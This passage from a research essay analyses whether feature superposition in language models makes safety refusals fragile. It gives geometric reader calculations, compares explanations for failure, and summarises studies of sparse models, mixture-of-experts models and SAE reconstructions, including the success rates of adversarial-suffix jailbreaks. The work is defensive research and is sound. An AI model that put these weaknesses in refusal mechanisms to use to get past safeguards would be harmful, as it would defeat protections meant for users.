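Suppose there is one nuisance in a plane, at an angle $\theta$ to the safety direction. Take $v = (1, 0)$ and $n = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Any permitted reader has the form $(1, b)$. It cancels the nuisance if $\cos\theta + b\sin\theta = 0$, which gives

$$r = (1, -\cot\theta), \qquad \lVert r \rVert = \frac{1}{\sin\theta}$$

A reader can therefore always cancel a single nuisance unless the two directions lie on the same line. But the reader gets longer as the angle between them shrinks, from length 1 at 90 degrees to 2 at 30 degrees and about 5.8 at 10 degrees. A longer reader amplifies noise in the activations. Noise of length 0.1 can change the output of a reader of length 1 by at most 0.1, but it can change the output of the reader at 10 degrees by up to 0.58. If the safety feature is active at 1 and the refusal threshold is 0.5, an error of that size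 can lower the output to 0.42, and the model answers a request it would otherwise have refused.

Now suppose that there are two nuisances, and that all three directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v = (1, 0), \qquad n_1 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad n_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The squared exposure of a reader $(1, b)$ is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{2}b^2$. It is lowest at $b = 0$, so the best reader is the safety direction itself, and $\chi^2 = 0.5$. The formula gives the same value, since $S$ is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so $\ell = 2/3$ and $1/\ell - 1 = 0.5$. A reader that cancels $n_1$ doubles its response to $n_2$, from −0.5 to −1. If all three features are active at 1, their directions add up to zero. The activations are then the same as when no feature is active, so no reader, linear or otherwise, could tell the two cases apart.

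In the earlier example of 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, each feature has a leverage of 0.2, so the same formula gives $\chi^2 = 4$. The ordinary readout already has this exposure, so no linear reader can do better.

Ahnouch and Elaachak use these quantities to sort drift into three kinds of problem:

- In a reader problem, the current reader has high exposure, but another reader of moderate length has little or none. Changing the readout repairs the behaviour.
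- In a conditioning problem, a cancelling reader exists but is so long that noise makes it useless. A compromise that cancels only part of the nuisance may still help.
- In a representation problem, $\chi$ is large. No linear reader can repair the behaviour, so the model has to represent the feature differently.

They built a synthetic example of each kind, all with an initial exposure of 0.88 and identical refusal scores on every sample. They then chose the best compromise reader that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point and tested it on new data.

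| Problem | Least exposure ($\chi$) | Length of cancelling reader | Drift before repair | Drift after repair | Accuracy of cancelling reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0 | 1.35 | 0.518 | 0.150 | 99.99% |
| Conditioning | 0 | 91.59 | 0.518 | 0.453 | 52.16% |
| Representation | 0.88 | None exists | 0.518 | 0.519 | – |

The three examples look identical if only refusals are measured, but a new reader greatly reduces drift in the first and has no effect on it in the last. Across 66 other synthetic arrangements, the ratio of $\chi$ to the initial exposure predicted how much drift remained after repair, with a rank correlation of 0.972. These results show that the method works when the data follow its linear model, as the synthetic data were designed to do.

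The only test on a real network used a multilingual sentence encoder and 300 professionally translated sentences. The score measured how closely each sentence matched a harmless English query, not refusal. The test found a conditioning problem. A cancelling reader existed, but its scores on new sentences correlated at only 0.26 with the original English scores. A compromise reader kept the correlation at 0.92 and reduced drift by 7% in the four languages used to design it and by 13% in three others.

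Applying this test to refusals in a language model would take two further steps. Researchers first have to check that the safety feature is present in the failing prompts. If a model never detects harm in Khmer, no reader will find the feature, and researchers could mistake the result for a representation problem. They also have to connect the new reader to the model's behaviour, for example by adding the refusal direction whenever the reader's score is high. Aziz and colleagues did something similar, and Qwen still answered many of the prompts that their classifier had flagged. In such cases, the failure may come from a later step.

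A representation problem doesn't prove superposition either. The safety direction may lie among the nuisance directions because the model has too few dimensions, or because the features have related meanings. Pairs matched for meaning could help distinguish these explanations, as with predicted failures.

All of this assumes that features behave linearly. Ahnouch and Elaachak suggest checking this by setting feature $i$ to one value and feature $j$ to another, then repeating the edits in the opposite order. If the features are linear, the order should matter only when their directions overlap, and the difference should match a value calculated from the overlap. Any mismatch shows that the linear picture is incomplete. In eight synthetic systems with added non-linear effects, the size of this mismatch predicted errors from combining three edits with a median rank correlation of 0.964, compared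 with 0.269 for the overlap alone.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares superposition with three other explanations for failure: safety training that covered too few cases, safety training that mainly changed the first few tokens of a response, and knowledge that unlearning hid but didn't remove.

| Explanation | Less superposition, same data | Failures predicted from geometry | One feature isolated | New reader of the same activations |
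|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Fewer failures | Yes, even for pairs matched for meaning | The isolated behaviour becomes more robust, but others don't | Repairs a reader problem, partly repairs a conditioning problem, and can't repair a representation problem |
| Insufficient coverage | Little change | No, failures follow gaps in the training data | Little change | Helps only if the model recognises harm in the missing kind of prompt |
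| First-few-tokens training | Little change | No, failures depend on how the answer begins | Little change | May detect harm, but helps only if the model can still refuse partway through an answer |
| Hidden knowledge | Little change if a threshold or the last layers hide it | No, recovery depends on what hid the knowledge | Little change | Recovers the knowledge |

If a new reader can recover hidden knowledge, unlearning failed to remove the information. The reader must also find nothing in inputs that lack the knowledge, as Samanta and colleagues' checks require.

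The new-reader test is the weakest of the four for telling superposition from insufficient coverage, because it can succeed or fail under either. It is more useful for deciding what to repair. Isolating a feature distinguishes the two causes better, because changing the angles between features should not fill a gap in the training data.

The explanations can also combine. Superposition might make knowledge difficult to remove, so that unlearning hides it instead. In that case, reducing superposition before unlearning would help, but reducing it afterwards might not.

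### Language models with less superposition

Testing superposition in language models requires a way to vary it. One candidate is the weight-sparse transformer, in which training forces most weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models on Python code. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They found the smallest part of each model that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error.

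For a given total number of weights, models with sparser weights predict text less well, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. A fair comparison of sparse and dense models would need to match them for prediction error, as Gao and colleagues did. The sparse model and the dense one trained on simple stories in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) could be a starting point.

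Gao and colleagues found a failure with a clear cause other than interference. A sparse model predicts how many brackets should close a Python list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list dilutes the average, so the model closes too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Failures can therefore carry over from one model to another because the models use the same flawed method, even if their overlapping features are not arranged similarly.

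Mixture-of-experts models are another candidate. They divide parts of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared 12 models by training probes to detect 58 concepts from small numbers of neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe could often detect a concept almost perfectly from a single neuron, while in ordinary models it usually needed several. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better on this measure than the ordinary 7-billion-parameter OLMo, so the total number of parameters doesn't explain the difference. Models that used a smaller share of their experts also tended to do better.

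This is weaker evidence about superposition than it seems. Herbst and colleagues chose the best expert for each concept and tested that expert only on the tokens sent to it. This gave mixture-of-experts models more candidates and possibly an easier task. The experts also add their results to shared activations, where features could overlap as much as in an ordinary model, even if each neuron inside an expert responds to only one thing.

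Some mixture-of-experts models are designed to be interpretable. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) presents MoE-X, which is based on the observation that wide networks with few active neurons tend to be easier to interpret. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) gives every layer 262,144 tiny experts. The two designs of its largest model, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 50.3% and 51.1% on eight standard tests, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model of similar size.

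Park and colleagues report that they could reduce toxic output, or alter the model's knowledge of particular subjects and languages, without lowering its general performance. This suggests that separating experts makes selective changes easier. But the result concerns changes that the developers made themselves, not whether a trained refusal survives jailbreaks or later fine-tuning.

Researchers could also vary the overlap between features directly during post-training. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) found that DPO consistently made neurons more monosemantic, and proposed a penalty on correlated features to increase the effect. With such a penalty, researchers could start every model from the same pretrained weights. They would still have to measure the angles between feature directions, because monosemantic neurons don't guarantee less superposition.

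In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tested a simpler change. They replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction while the model was running, then searched for adversarial suffixes that worked against the modified model. Across six models, the median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for a gradient-based attack, and from 19.35% to 9.7% for an attack that doesn't use gradients.

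They also varied how many SAE features were active at once in Gemma 2 9B. The table shows how often suffixes made for one version of the model worked on the other.

| Active SAE features per token | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for the original, tested with the SAE | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
| Made with the SAE, tested on the original | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

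The fewer features the SAE used, the less often suffixes made for the original model worked. This would be expected if the suffixes relied on many small interfering activations that a sparse reconstruction leaves out. But a sparser reconstruction also loses more of the other detail in the activations, and adversarial suffixes are often fragile. Several of the defences that Saiyed and colleagues discuss work by adding noise, so losing detail could by itself disrupt a suffix.

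The SAE also doesn't alter the model's weights or the way its earlier layers pack features together, so the experiment changes what later layers receive without reducing superposition in the model itself. SAE reconstructions can also lower the model's performance. When Park and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B with them, its average score on the eight tests fell from 57.1% to 47.3% with one set of SAEs and to 33.7% with another.

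### A proposed experiment

The following proposed experiment draws on these designs. It would use a small language model with several hundred dimensions per layer, trained on simple stories. Safety training would teach the model to stop with a fixed refusal sentence when a character plans to hurt someone.

1. Train an SAE on a middle layer and choose fifty features unrelated to harm, such as weather or food. They should have directions nearly at right angles to one another and rarely occur together in the training stories.
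2. Freeze the model up to that layer, so that the fifty directions can't move. Add a small module that detects harmful plans and writes the result along a chosen direction $v$, then train the later layers to refuse.
3. Choose $v$ in one of three ways: at right angles to all fifty features, with a cosine of −0.1 to each of them, or at random.
4. Leave stories written as letters out of the safety data for half of the models. Train ten models for each of the six combinations, and compare models that refuse equally often on ordinary stories.
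5. Before testing, calculate the predicted interference for a new set of harmful stories, some of which combine many of the fifty features.

Stories that combine many of these features are unusual for every model, so the gap in coverage is the same for all three choices of $v$. If interference causes failures, these stories should prevent refusals mainly in the models with cosines of −0.1. If gaps in coverage cause them, letters should produce more failures in models whose safety training included no letters, by about the same amount for each choice of $v$. The design can measure each effect even if both occur.

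Removing $v$ from the activations should stop the refusals in every model. If it doesn't, the later layers are detecting harm in some other way, and the comparison is invalid. Researchers should also repeat the tests with the first five tokens of a harmful continuation already in place. If this causes the same number of failures for every choice of $v$, the first few tokens matter regardless of the geometry.

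A new reader should work well here. If $v$ has a cosine of −0.1 with each of fifty perpendicular directions, the part of $v$ in their span has length $0.1\sqrt{50} \approx 0.71$, and the part perpendicular to them also has length 0.71. A reader of length $1/0.71 \approx 1.4$ along this second part can therefore detect $v$ without responding to any of the fifty features or amplifying noise much. If the later layers learn such a reader during safety training, as they might, refusals would survive despite the overlap, and the experiment would show that training can avoid interference when there are enough dimensions.

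Researchers could also use the same models to test whether later fine-tuning weakens refusals through overlap. They would unfreeze all the weights and train the models on harmless stories about the fifty subjects. If strengthening the subjects' features lowers the refusal readout, refusals should fall most in the models with cosines of −0.1.
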